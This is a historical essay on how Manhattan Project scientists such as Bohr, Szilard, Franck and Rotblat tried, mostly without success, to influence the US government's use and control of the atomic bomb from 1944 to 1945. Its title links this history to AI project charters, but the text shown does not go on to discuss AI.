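# How Manhattan Project scientists tried to limit their government's use of the bomb, and what this suggests for AI project charters

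## Who controlled the bomb project, and what its scientists could do about it

The Manhattan Project was the US Army programme, run by General Leslie Groves from 1942, that built the first atomic bombs. Between 1944 and 1954 some of its scientists tried to influence how the United States used the bomb and who would control atomic energy afterwards. They appealed privately to heads of government, wrote an internal report, signed a petition, lobbied Congress and gave formal advice to the agency that took over from the Army. Most of these attempts failed. Their experience bears on whether an AI project's charter, a founding document that states what the project may and may not do, can still constrain the project when its host state (the government with legal authority over its territory and people) wants something else.

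Fear of a German bomb started the work. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt warning that extremely powerful bombs of a new type might be possible. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had conceived and written the letter. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that October. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler alone possess such weapons. Henry Stimson, Secretary of War from 1940 to 1945, recalled in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that American leaders thought the Germans were ahead in 1941 and 1942, and gave this as a main reason for the haste. The leaders were wrong but had little means of knowing it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence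 unit, established only late in the war that the German programme had never left the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready, and many of the scientists lost their original reason for the work. To many of them, continuing looked like a change of purpose, but the officials above them had a wider purpose and were following a settled plan. Arjun Makhijani finds what he calls fragmentary evidence that senior planners assumed as early as May 1943 that the first target would be Japanese. On 23 April 1945, two weeks before the German surrender, Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, defined the bomb's purpose as winning the present war sooner and keeping the United States in the lead afterwards. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* describes the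 programme's single purpose as getting a bomb before Germany, but adds that no responsible official ever questioned that the government would use it.

### Command and sites

Authority ran from the President to Stimson, then to Groves, then to the laboratory directors. From 1 May 1943, Stimson answered directly to the President for the whole project. His chief advisers were Groves, the Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Even Bush, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to back the project, had limited authority. According to the physicist Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, in December 1941 Roosevelt kept the international side in his own hands and left Bush responsible only for technical liaison.

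Groves took charge on 17 September 1942, by the chronology in the American Institute of Physics' *Manhattan Project*, and within months had settled on most of the main sites:

- Chicago, where the Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab), under the physicist Arthur Compton, worked out how to make plutonium in a nuclear reactor. Most of the organised dissent of 1945 arose here.
- Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where large plants separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs.
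- Hanford, Washington, where the chemical company DuPont built three reactors to produce plutonium in quantity.
- Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bombs themselves.

The directors had wide freedom over technical questions but no authority over what happened to the product. Groves had at first wanted still more control at Los Alamos. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes his plan for a military laboratory where the scientists would be uniformed officers.

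### Secrecy inside the project

Compartmentalization was the security rule that workers could learn only what their own tasks required. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, gives the fullest account of it. Project regulations allowed people classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. Managers were to divide staff into small teams, none of which could inspect or discuss another's work. Groves later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and argued that it also kept people to their tasks.

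Written agreements applied the rule between sites. In June 1943 Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer to decide what scientists at Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. They allowed only information that would benefit the work at both places, named the people who could exchange it, and set the procedures. They excluded production reactors, military weapons and development schedules. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Oppenheimer did win weekly scientific meetings for the senior staff at Los Alamos, but what they heard there stayed at Los Alamos.

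Scientists complained bitterly about the rule, mostly because of delay. Szilard, by then at the Met Lab, told Congress after the war that without it the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. The physicist James Franck, also of the Met Lab, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, though he thought the rule had wasted a great deal of talent and time. The rule also made it harder to argue about the bomb's use. A chemist in Chicago had no official way of learning when a bomb would be ready or what it was meant for, and no right to raise the matter with a colleague in New Mexico who might share the worry. Some information got through anyway, as Szilard observed, but it was hard for scientists to organise when they depended on leaks.

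The same rule made it hard for scientists to take objections to Congress, because few members were allowed to know that the project existed. Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February 1944, and four senators heard the same account that June, because the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year. Almost all other members knew nothing about it. Senator Harry Truman, who became President when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, had asked about the project and accepted a refusal.

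Clearance and the Espionage Act of 1917 reinforced compartmentalization. Clearance was official permission to see secret material. Groves could overrule his own security officers to grant it, and in July 1943 he did so for Oppenheimer, whose past associations with Communists had led an Army investigator to recommend sternly warning or replacing him. The Espionage Act made it a crime to pass defence information to people not entitled to it, and the same investigator wanted Groves to brief Oppenheimer on the Act "and its ramifications". Agents also worked under cover in laboratories and plants, censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and bodyguards accompanied Oppenheimer, Compton and other leading scientists almost everywhere.

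### The Interim Committee

In May 1945, with a test of the bomb approaching, Stimson set up a committee to advise on the bomb and on what should follow the war. He called it the Interim Committee because it was to last only until Congress created something permanent. Stimson took the chair, with his assistant George Harrison as deputy. The other members were:

- James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, as Truman's personal representative
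- Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy
- William Clayton, Assistant Secretary of State
- Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton (Arthur's brother), the three scientific administrators.

The Interim Committee's official task, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), was to report on "temporary war controls and later publicity" and to recommend postwar research, controls and legislation. That wording does not mention whether or how to use the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* nonetheless counts wartime use as part of the committee's charge, and on 1 June the members recommended that the United States use the bomb against Japan. Stimson wrote that the committee's function was "entirely advisory" and that he had reached the same conclusions independently. Groves later said the committee was meant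 less to provide advice than to show the public and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. He had never wanted his authority diluted, which is a reason for some caution about his view of the committee's value, but nothing in Stimson's account contradicts him on its power.

A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised the committee: Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes the panel as the connection between the scientists and the policy makers. All four had held important positions in the project from its beginning, and three ran laboratories under Groves, so the scientists' one formal channel to the policy makers went through their own managers.

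### What a scientist could do

A scientist who objected had six options, at least in principle. The table shows each option's legal status for a civilian employee and whether anyone used it before August 1945 to influence the bomb's use or control.

| Means | Lawful? | Tried during the war? |
|---|---|---|
| Private appeal to a leader | Yes, if the listener was entitled to the secret | Yes, by Szilard and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr |
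| Internal memorandum | Yes, through official channels | Yes, the Franck Report of June 1945 |
| Petition to the President | Yes, if it stayed within secret channels | Yes, Szilard's petition of July 1945 |
| Resignation | Yes, though not for soldiers | Once on moral grounds, by Joseph Rotblat |
| Leak | No | To Soviet agents, yes; no known leak to the American public as a protest |
| Refusal to work | Usually, at the cost of the job; not for soldiers | No known collective refusal |

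Some secrets did escape, and the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The National Counterintelligence Center attributes most leaks to carelessness or ignorance and counts about one hundred instances of espionage. Officials punished offenders promptly, sometimes without going to court. When investigators found Berkeley employees passing information to the Soviet Union, the laboratory dismissed them and the Army, when possible, drafted them into posts where it could watch them.

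Scientists could lawfully resign, and the physicist Edward Condon, a senior man at Los Alamos, did so in open anger in April 1943. But he was objecting to compartmentalization, and he went back to war work at Westinghouse. Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left because of the bomb's purpose. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal *Science*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

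As Rotblat tells it in *Rotblat Account*, his doubts began in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat admitted he could not vouch for the exact words. Conversations with Bohr about a coming arms race worried him further, and when it became clear towards the end of the year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then produced a thick dossier that made him out to be a Soviet spy. Rotblat refuted it, and the officer conceded it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

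Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. One physicist could be replaced, and because he had been ordered to keep silent, his resignation could not prompt colleagues to ask themselves whether they should leave too. The magazine that published his *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) presented it as the first time he had told his reasons. From conversations before and after he left, Rotblat concluded that the colleagues who shared his scruples had stayed out of scientific curiosity, in the hope of saving American lives in the war with Japan, or out of fear for their careers. Most of the others, he thought, were content to let someone else decide. This is one man's judgement, written forty years later, but it fits the fact that nobody else resigned on moral grounds.

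### No limit on use in any founding document

Scientists using any of these means had no rule to appeal to, because no founding document limited what the government could do with the bomb. Roosevelt and his advisers had committed themselves to producing a weapon, and Stimson wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard the President or any other responsible official suggest that it should not be used in war. Even the decision to use the bomb produced few written records. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, finds that the closest thing to a presidential directive was an order of 25 July 1945 from the acting Army Chief of Staff to the air force commander, General Carl Spaatz.

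The only formal restraint was a veto held by Britain. In the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), signed on 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and the British Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would ever use the bomb against the other, or use it against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent after what Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, calls "some minor discussion" between Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record the formal consent, given on 4 July 1945, in a couple of sentences. The Quebec Agreement gave the scientists no standing. It also barred either country from sharing information with third parties without the other's consent, which made an early approach to the Soviet Union harder.

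### Timeline, 1939 to 1954

- **August–October 1939:** Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt, who sets up a uranium committee.
- **December 1941:** The American programme turns to an all-out effort to build a bomb.
- **September 1942:** Groves takes command.
- **August 1943:** Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement.
- **May–August 1944:** Bohr meets Churchill and then Roosevelt.
- **December 1944:** Rotblat leaves.
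- **April 1945:** Roosevelt dies and Truman succeeds him.
- **May 1945:** Germany surrenders; the Interim Committee holds its first meeting on 9 May.
- **June 1945:** Franck and six colleagues at the Met Lab complete their report.
- **July 1945:** The first test succeeds on 16 July; Szilard dates the final version of his petition 17 July.
- **August 1945:** The United States bombs Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.
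- **June–August 1946:** The United States presents a plan for international control to the United Nations; Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act.
- **January 1947:** The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) takes over from the Army.
- **August–October 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb; the AEC's scientific advisers oppose an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb.
- **January 1950:** Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.
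- **April–June 1954:** A security board hears the case against Oppenheimer, and the AEC withdraws his clearance.

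## Private appeals to Roosevelt, Churchill and Byrnes, 1944–1945

The scientists had no founding rule to invoke, so the first who tried to change policy went in person to the men who made it. Niels Bohr saw Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and Leo Szilard saw James Byrnes in May 1945. Both warned of an atomic arms race with the Soviet Union, but neither changed the policy. Between these meetings, Vannevar Bush and James Conant made much the same case to Stimson from inside the government. Their attempt helps show whether Bohr and Szilard failed because they argued badly or because the leaders wanted something else.

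### Bohr's case for consulting the Soviet Union

Bohr, one of the most eminent physicists alive, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the project when he reached England. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) includes extracts from the memoranda he went on to write for the American and British governments. He argued that the bomb would change all future warfare and that the first countries to have it would not be the only ones for long, because production would become simpler until any large industrial nation could manage it. In July 1944 he wrote that unless the powers agreed on control in time, any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

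Bohr thought international control would require scientists everywhere to share their findings and every major industrial and military plant to be open to international inspection. He expected governments to accept such intrusion more easily if they began discussing it while they were still allies. He therefore wanted consultations to start before there was any question of using the bomb, and he hoped that starting early would help create the necessary trust. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 also called for international control, but it judged inspection insufficient and proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous activities.

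Bohr believed that an approach to Moscow would meet with "loyal co-operation", but nobody ever tested this belief. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he knew of the Soviet government's contempt for candour and thought that an open world would not be quite in its character. He saw this as a reason to consult it very early. Soviet agents were already taking secrets from the project, so an approach would have revealed less than Churchill and Roosevelt supposed.

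Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and afterwards, with Churchill's permission, sent him a report dated 22 May. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944) described the scale of the American work and how well British and American scientists were cooperating. It discussed relations between countries only at the end, so a busy prime minister could have taken it for a progress report.

Bohr reached Roosevelt in August through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had told the President that he was very worried about how governments would handle the bomb after the war. Roosevelt met Bohr briefly and listened. Bohr wrote to him again on 7 September, insisting that the powers needed an agreement on international control. A Soviet physics journal later printed this letter as *The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA* (1944).

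### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Less than two weeks later Churchill visited Roosevelt at Hyde Park, the President's home in New York State. They recorded their conclusions in an aide-mémoire, a short note of what two parties have agreed. Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, made three points:

- They did not accept the suggestion of telling the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, with a view to an international agreement on its control and use. Secrecy would continue. Once a bomb was available, it "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", with a warning that the bombardment would continue until Japan surrendered.
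- Full collaboration between the two governments would continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it. A fuller text, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), specifies both military and commercial purposes.
- Officials would look into Bohr's activities and make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

The surviving texts are dated 18 and 19 September. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* prints the few official papers its editors could find on the Hyde Park talks, so the aide-mémoire is the main evidence of what the two leaders thought of Bohr's plan. Senior Americans had trouble obtaining it. After Roosevelt's death, Stimson had to ask the British for a copy, and Churchill explained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* that a trusted officer had flown the photographed copy out to him.

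On 22 September Roosevelt called Bush to the White House to meet with him, Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief military adviser, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) describes Roosevelt as "very much disturbed in regard to security". The President wanted to know how much Bohr knew, whether his colleagues trusted him, and how a Supreme Court justice had heard of the project. Bush and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr's usefulness. On 23 September Bush discussed the matter with Groves. Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated the same day, records that they agreed there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work.

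Bush believed that Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would keep by controlling the bomb together. The last point was nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written in July. Bush seems to have learned of Bohr's views second-hand. He himself favoured a plan very like Bohr's, and evidently did not know that they agreed.

### The same case from inside the government

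Bush and Conant had approached Stimson on 19 September. According to Atomic Archive, they reasoned that a free country could not keep the secret for long, so the government should release selected information about the project. The White House meeting made Bush more anxious. Roosevelt spoke of a complete exchange with Britain after the war. He had evidently discussed this with Churchill at their Quebec conference that month, where Cherwell was the only technical adviser. Bush disagreed with the idea, but could not say so in front of Cherwell.

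Bush took his worries to Stimson on 25 September. As he reported in a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he thought that Roosevelt meant to hold the bomb closely with Churchill, presumably to control the peace of the world. Such a policy might drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to "a clash, say 20 years from now". Bush believed that a full scientific exchange among all countries would make a secret race less likely, and he wanted the government to study an international agreement on control. Stimson agreed, but he was very pessimistic about holding Roosevelt's attention long enough. He still thought they should try, even if all they did was complete the record.

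Bush and Conant sent Stimson their memorandum on 30 September. According to *International Control*, from the Department of Energy's information office (OSTI), they mainly argued that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years, and that governments might forestall a fatal competition by exchanging all scientific information freely under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005) notes that the memorandum also covered hydrogen bombs. Burr cites the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg, who trace the memorandum to the two men's alarm at Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that an Anglo-American monopoly could last.

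Stimson was not yet convinced. In October Bush tried a less direct approach. He and Conant worked openly on rules for biological weapons, partly as a secret trial of the rules they would later recommend for the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes this approach in *Biological Warfare* (2012).

The question reached Roosevelt again on 15 March 1945, at his last meeting with Stimson. In his 1947 article, Stimson recalled describing two schools of thought to him. One favoured secret control by the countries that already had the project, and the other favoured international control with freedom of science and access. Stimson told Roosevelt that he had to settle the matter before the first bomb fell. Roosevelt agreed, but he died four weeks later without settling it.

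### Szilard's route to Byrnes

Szilard had earlier argued for using the bomb. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he wrote to Bush in January 1944 urging faster work, because he thought the public would not make the sacrifices peace required unless it had seen atomic weapons used in the war. By the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, he was asking colleagues at the Met Lab what the work was now for. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he saw no point in talking to Groves, Bush or Conant, and that secrecy kept him from approaching the middle levels of government. He therefore appealed to the President, the only person he felt sure he could lawfully address.

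Szilard's memorandum was about the arms race. He estimated that within six years another country could build up bombs equal to ten million tons of TNT, at a cost of about $500 million. The United States was especially exposed, because thirty million of its people lived in cities of more than 250,000. Szilard asked whether the government should delay revealing the bomb and using it on Japan until the United States was in a better position to negotiate controls. He also asked whether two years of improving production would make the Soviet Union readier to cooperate. The memorandum did not flatly oppose using the bomb. It also proposed a small Cabinet subcommittee to which scientists could bring their recommendations.

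Albert Einstein wrote a letter introducing Szilard to Roosevelt on 25 March. Szilard could not tell him what the trouble was because of secrecy rules, so Einstein could only vouch for Szilard's judgement and report Szilard's concern that the scientists had too little contact with the Cabinet. Eleanor Roosevelt offered Szilard an appointment for 8 May. He showed the memorandum to Arthur Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside channels, but Compton said he hoped the President would read it. Minutes later, Compton's assistant brought the news that Roosevelt had died.

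Szilard knew nobody who could reach Truman, though he knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt. He reasoned that such a large project must employ somebody from Kansas City, Truman's political base, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary, Matthew Connelly, read the memorandum, called it a serious matter, and, on the President's instructions, sent Szilard to see Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard went there on 28 May with Walter Bartky, the associate director of the Met Lab, and Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia University. None of them knew that Byrnes was going to be appointed Secretary of State, or understood why Truman had sent them to a man with no public office.

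In Szilard's account, Byrnes read the memorandum and then disputed it. When Szilard said that using the bomb on Japan might soon make the Soviet Union an atomic power, Byrnes replied that Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard answered that the Russians had access to rich ore in Czechoslovakia, and that a country that large almost certainly had low-grade ore, which would now be enough. Szilard thought the government should not reveal the bomb, even by testing it, until it had a policy for the postwar world. Byrnes said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars, and asked how the government would get money for atomic research if it had no results to show.

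Byrnes then brought up the Soviet troops in Hungary and Romania. As Szilard recalled it, Byrnes thought that Russia "might be more manageable if impressed by American military might", which astonished Szilard. Byrnes added that Szilard, as a Hungarian, would surely not want the Russians to stay in Hungary indefinitely. Szilard did not want that, but the remark offended his sense of proportion because he was worried about an arms race that might destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union. He left the meeting deeply depressed.

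Byrnes mainly remembered Szilard's behaviour. In his memoir *All in One Lifetime* (1958), he wrote that Szilard complained of knowing too little about the government's plans and wanted scientists to discuss them with the Cabinet, which Byrnes thought undesirable. Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policy made a bad impression on Byrnes, who found the other two visitors less aggressive. The two accounts are fairly consistent, since the memorandum did ask for access to the Cabinet. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Byrnes flatly refused to pass the memorandum on to Truman.

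On his way home, Szilard stopped in Washington to see Oppenheimer, who was there for a meeting of the Interim Committee. Oppenheimer thought the United States should tell the Russians about the bomb before using it on Japanese cities, and asked Szilard whether the Russians wouldn't then understand. "They'll understand it only too well," Szilard replied. In Chicago he found the Army furious. Groves summoned Bartky and told him that Szilard had gravely breached security by giving a secret document to Byrnes, who did not know how to handle such papers. To calm things down, Compton set up the committee under James Franck that restated the arms-race argument in June.

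### Did the leaders misunderstand or disagree?

There is real evidence that the scientists made their case poorly. Bohr's views reached Bush in a garbled form. Roosevelt and Churchill wrote of informing "the world", although Bohr had proposed consulting allies as a first step. Frankfurter's help also made Roosevelt suspicious of Bohr. Szilard irritated Byrnes, the one man who could have taken his paper to Truman.

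Yet the aide-mémoire shows that Roosevelt and Churchill understood the purpose of Bohr's plan. They explicitly rejected an international agreement on control and committed themselves instead to a British-American partnership. If Bohr had spoken more clearly, he might have avoided being investigated, but he probably would not have persuaded Churchill, who adamantly rejected the plan. It is harder to judge whether he could have persuaded Roosevelt. Three or four days after the Hyde Park meeting, Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should use the bomb on Japan or only test it at home and threaten to use it. Bush thought Roosevelt had worked out his postwar policy "only part way through".

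Byrnes understood Szilard well enough to answer him, and his view of Russia was not unusual. In diary entries for 14 and 15 May 1945, two weeks before the Spartanburg meeting, Stimson described the bomb as part of a "royal straight flush" and as the "master card" in dealing with Moscow (quoted in Burr). By then he had had the Bush–Conant memorandum for more than seven months. Bush and Conant had known him for years and had broken no security rule, so his example is strong evidence that better manners or clearer prose would not have been enough. In a paper he gave Truman in July, Stimson still advised going slowly on any disclosure and exploring how the American head start could win changes in the Soviet system.

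The scientists were right about how soon Russia could build a bomb, which was part of the disagreement. Szilard reports that Byrnes's earlier memoir, *Speaking Frankly*, gave an estimate of seven to fifteen years. Szilard and the younger scientists said no more than five. Szilard also recalled Bush and Conant guessing about fifteen, but their own memorandum gave three or four. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Leaders who expected a long monopoly had more reason to use it for bargaining, and Byrnes got his information about uranium from Groves, whom no visiting scientist could easily contradict.

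Szilard came to think that Byrnes had been right on one point. He decided that governments do not make policy until they are under pressure, and that a secret bomb would have put them under none. Private appeals put no pressure on leaders either. Bohr and Szilard had no right to a hearing or a reply, and because the subject was secret, they could not tell the public that a leader had turned them down.

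## The Franck Report, June 1945

Unlike Bohr and Szilard, James Franck had negotiated a right to be heard. When Arthur Compton asked him to head the Met Lab's chemistry division, Franck set a condition, which his grandson describes in *James Franck* (von Hippel, 2010). If the bomb was ready before any other country had built one, he wanted to give his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government. In June 1945 he acted on that condition. He and six colleagues wrote a secret report arguing against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, and he took it to Washington himself, but he only got to see an assistant. Nine days later the Interim Committee confirmed its advice to use the bomb without warning.

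### How the committee came to write it

A U.S. Army history dates the first doubts at the Met Lab to early 1945, when small groups began to question whether using the weapon was wise. The scientists had time for this because most of the laboratory's work was finished, and their discussions grew more intense after Germany surrendered. On 1 June the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb. Compton briefed his staff on the committee's findings the next day, which according to Atomic Archive prompted a flurry of activity. Compton believed scientists should have a large part in the decision. He also had to deal with the Army's anger over Szilard's visit to Byrnes.

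Franck wrote a first draft on 5 June. The next day Compton appointed six panels to study what atomic energy would mean after the war, and gave Franck the one on social and political questions. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) lists the members as Franck, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Seaborg's team did most of the chemistry division's work. Rabinowitch drafted the final text, and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

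Franck's own draft was blunter about the war than the final version. He wrote that the bomb would "probably not be needed to win the war with Japan" and would probably not shorten it much. In the First World War, the German army had recruited him into its project to release chlorine gas at the front, and he later tested gas masks in Berlin. Von Hippel suggests that this experience may have made him more alert to the ethical and political questions. Poison gas is the report's main example of a weapon that the United States owned and chose not to use.

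### The argument against a surprise attack

Franck and colleagues wrote as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind, and they claimed no authority on national policy. They argued that science had often supplied protection against the weapons it made possible, but that scientists could promise none against the bomb. Safety would have to come from political agreement between countries. To show this, they went through the ways the United States might try to protect itself alone.

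The Franck Report argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. British scientists already knew as much about the basic science as the Americans, French physicists would catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the principles in 1940. After the war, the project's staff would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems.

A monopoly on uranium looked no better. Western countries controlled the largest known deposits, but not the Czechoslovak mines that Szilard had mentioned to Byrnes. The Soviet Union was already mining radium and, with a fifth of the world's land, very likely had large uranium reserves. According to Wellerstein's *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012), Groves nevertheless considered control of the ores even more important than secrecy to an American monopoly.

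The committee also rejected the idea that the United States could rely on its industrial lead. Greater industrial strength would produce more and better bombs, but a larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack. A weaker country that feared being outnumbered might be strongly tempted to strike first. It could hide bombs in American cities and explode them together. The Americans would then have to retaliate by air, perhaps against a country whose people and factories were spread over a huge area. The only defence the committee could see was to disperse American industry and the populations of the largest cities, so that no 500 square miles of the country would be worth attacking. The committee acknowledged the "staggering difficulties" of doing this and included the proposal mainly to show what the country would face without an agreement.

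The Franck Report's technical estimates were, if anything, too cautious. It suggested that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, enough to destroy about three square miles of a city. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki two months later had a force of about 21,000 tons, according to Burr. Compartmentalization probably explains the error.

The committee thought an agreement was possible because every country had reason to fear atomic war. Even the Soviet Union, which was large enough to survive an attack, would dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. The obstacle was a lack of trust, so it mattered a great deal how the world first learned of the bomb. If the United States secretly prepared such an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly used it, other countries would find it hard to believe that the American government wanted to abolish it. The committee expected even allies and neutral countries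 to be deeply shocked. It thought Americans might object too, because polls showed that they opposed using poison gas even to end the war sooner.

The committee weighed this loss of trust against a military gain it considered fairly small. It doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, because ordinary bombing would already have burned most of the country's major cities. It also answered the argument, which Byrnes had made to Szilard two weeks earlier, that Congress would want results for the money it had spent. The committee wrote that Americans could understand keeping a weapon ready only for an extreme emergency.

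### Demonstrate the bomb, or keep it hidden

The committee's recommendation depended on whether international control was achievable. If it was, they wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations, and then offer to renounce the weapon and help set up a system of supervision. They did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum telling Japan to surrender or at least evacuate the target area.

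If control was not achievable, the committee thought even a demonstration might be a mistake. It argued that any revelation would start an arms race, so the United States should put it off while increasing its lead. The project had needed about three years to produce its first nuclear explosives, by slow and expensive methods. The committee believed that a second stage, which would turn common uranium and thorium into bomb material, could yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Szilard had urged a similar delay on Byrnes. But if Congress and the public would not pay for further work without seeing a result, the committee warned, waiting could be worse than a demonstration, because enough information might leak to start other countries racing anyway.

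A surprise attack was therefore a bad choice whether one was hopeful or pessimistic about international control, which was the strongest part of the case. Its weakness was that it did not settle whether to show the bomb to the world or keep it secret. The committee left that choice to the country's political leaders and asked them to treat it as a matter of long-range national policy.

The proposals for control were preliminary. The simplest was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international control board would live at the mines, and each country would receive too little ore to separate bomb material on a large scale. This would also rule out nuclear power. A system that required more trust would allow unlimited production but track every pound of uranium mined. To stop countries from building up stocks they could quickly turn into bombs, an agreement could require them to dilute the purified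 material. The diluted material would still run a power plant, but using it in a weapon would take two or three years of further development. The Franck Report insisted that signatures alone would not be enough, and that any attempt to obstruct the inspectors should count as breaking the agreement.

### The forecast and the Soviet test

The committee predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even if the United States kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the estimate for the head start was nearly exact.

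The Franck Report was much less accurate about when a rival would catch up with the United States. By February 1956, more than ten years after Hiroshima, the United States had between 4,000 and 5,000 fission bombs and the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many, according to von Hippel. The Soviet stockpile did not pass the American peak of more than 30,000 warheads until the 1980s. Franck and his colleagues might have replied that a few hundred bombs were enough for the kind of attack they feared.

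The first forecast was accurate, but a demonstration might not have prevented the race. Stalin had not made his bomb programme a high priority before Hiroshima. Afterwards he put the head of his secret police in charge and gave the programme whatever it needed, which fits the committee's warning. But David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet programme whom von Hippel quotes, thinks Stalin "would still have wanted a bomb of his own" whatever the United States did. A successful demonstration would also have shown him that the weapon worked. It might have improved the chances of negotiation and perhaps led to a smaller race, but nobody can now test either possibility.

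### From Chicago to the Interim Committee

Franck travelled to Washington on 12 June with Compton and Compton's deputy, Norman Hilberry. They hoped to give the report to Stimson. Von Hippel writes that Stimson was out of town, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says an aide falsely told Franck that he was. Either way, they left the report with Stimson's staff.

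In a covering note, Compton urged Stimson to study the report but criticised it for two omissions. It did not mention the "probable net saving of many lives" if the bomb ended the war sooner, or that, if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. The first criticism was not quite fair, because the report had twice mentioned the saving of American lives and had argued that later harm might outweigh it. But it did not estimate the number of lives at stake or discuss the losses the war would cause while the government arranged a demonstration or waited.

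Compton also belonged to the Scientific Panel, which was already considering a demonstration. He had raised the idea at the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May, and the committee had asked the Panel whether it could devise one that seemed likely to end the war. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) gave the Panel's answer. Its four physicists reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them would harm later negotiations. Others wanted to use the bomb at once to save American lives, and thought this would also improve international prospects. The Panel leaned towards the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military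 use".

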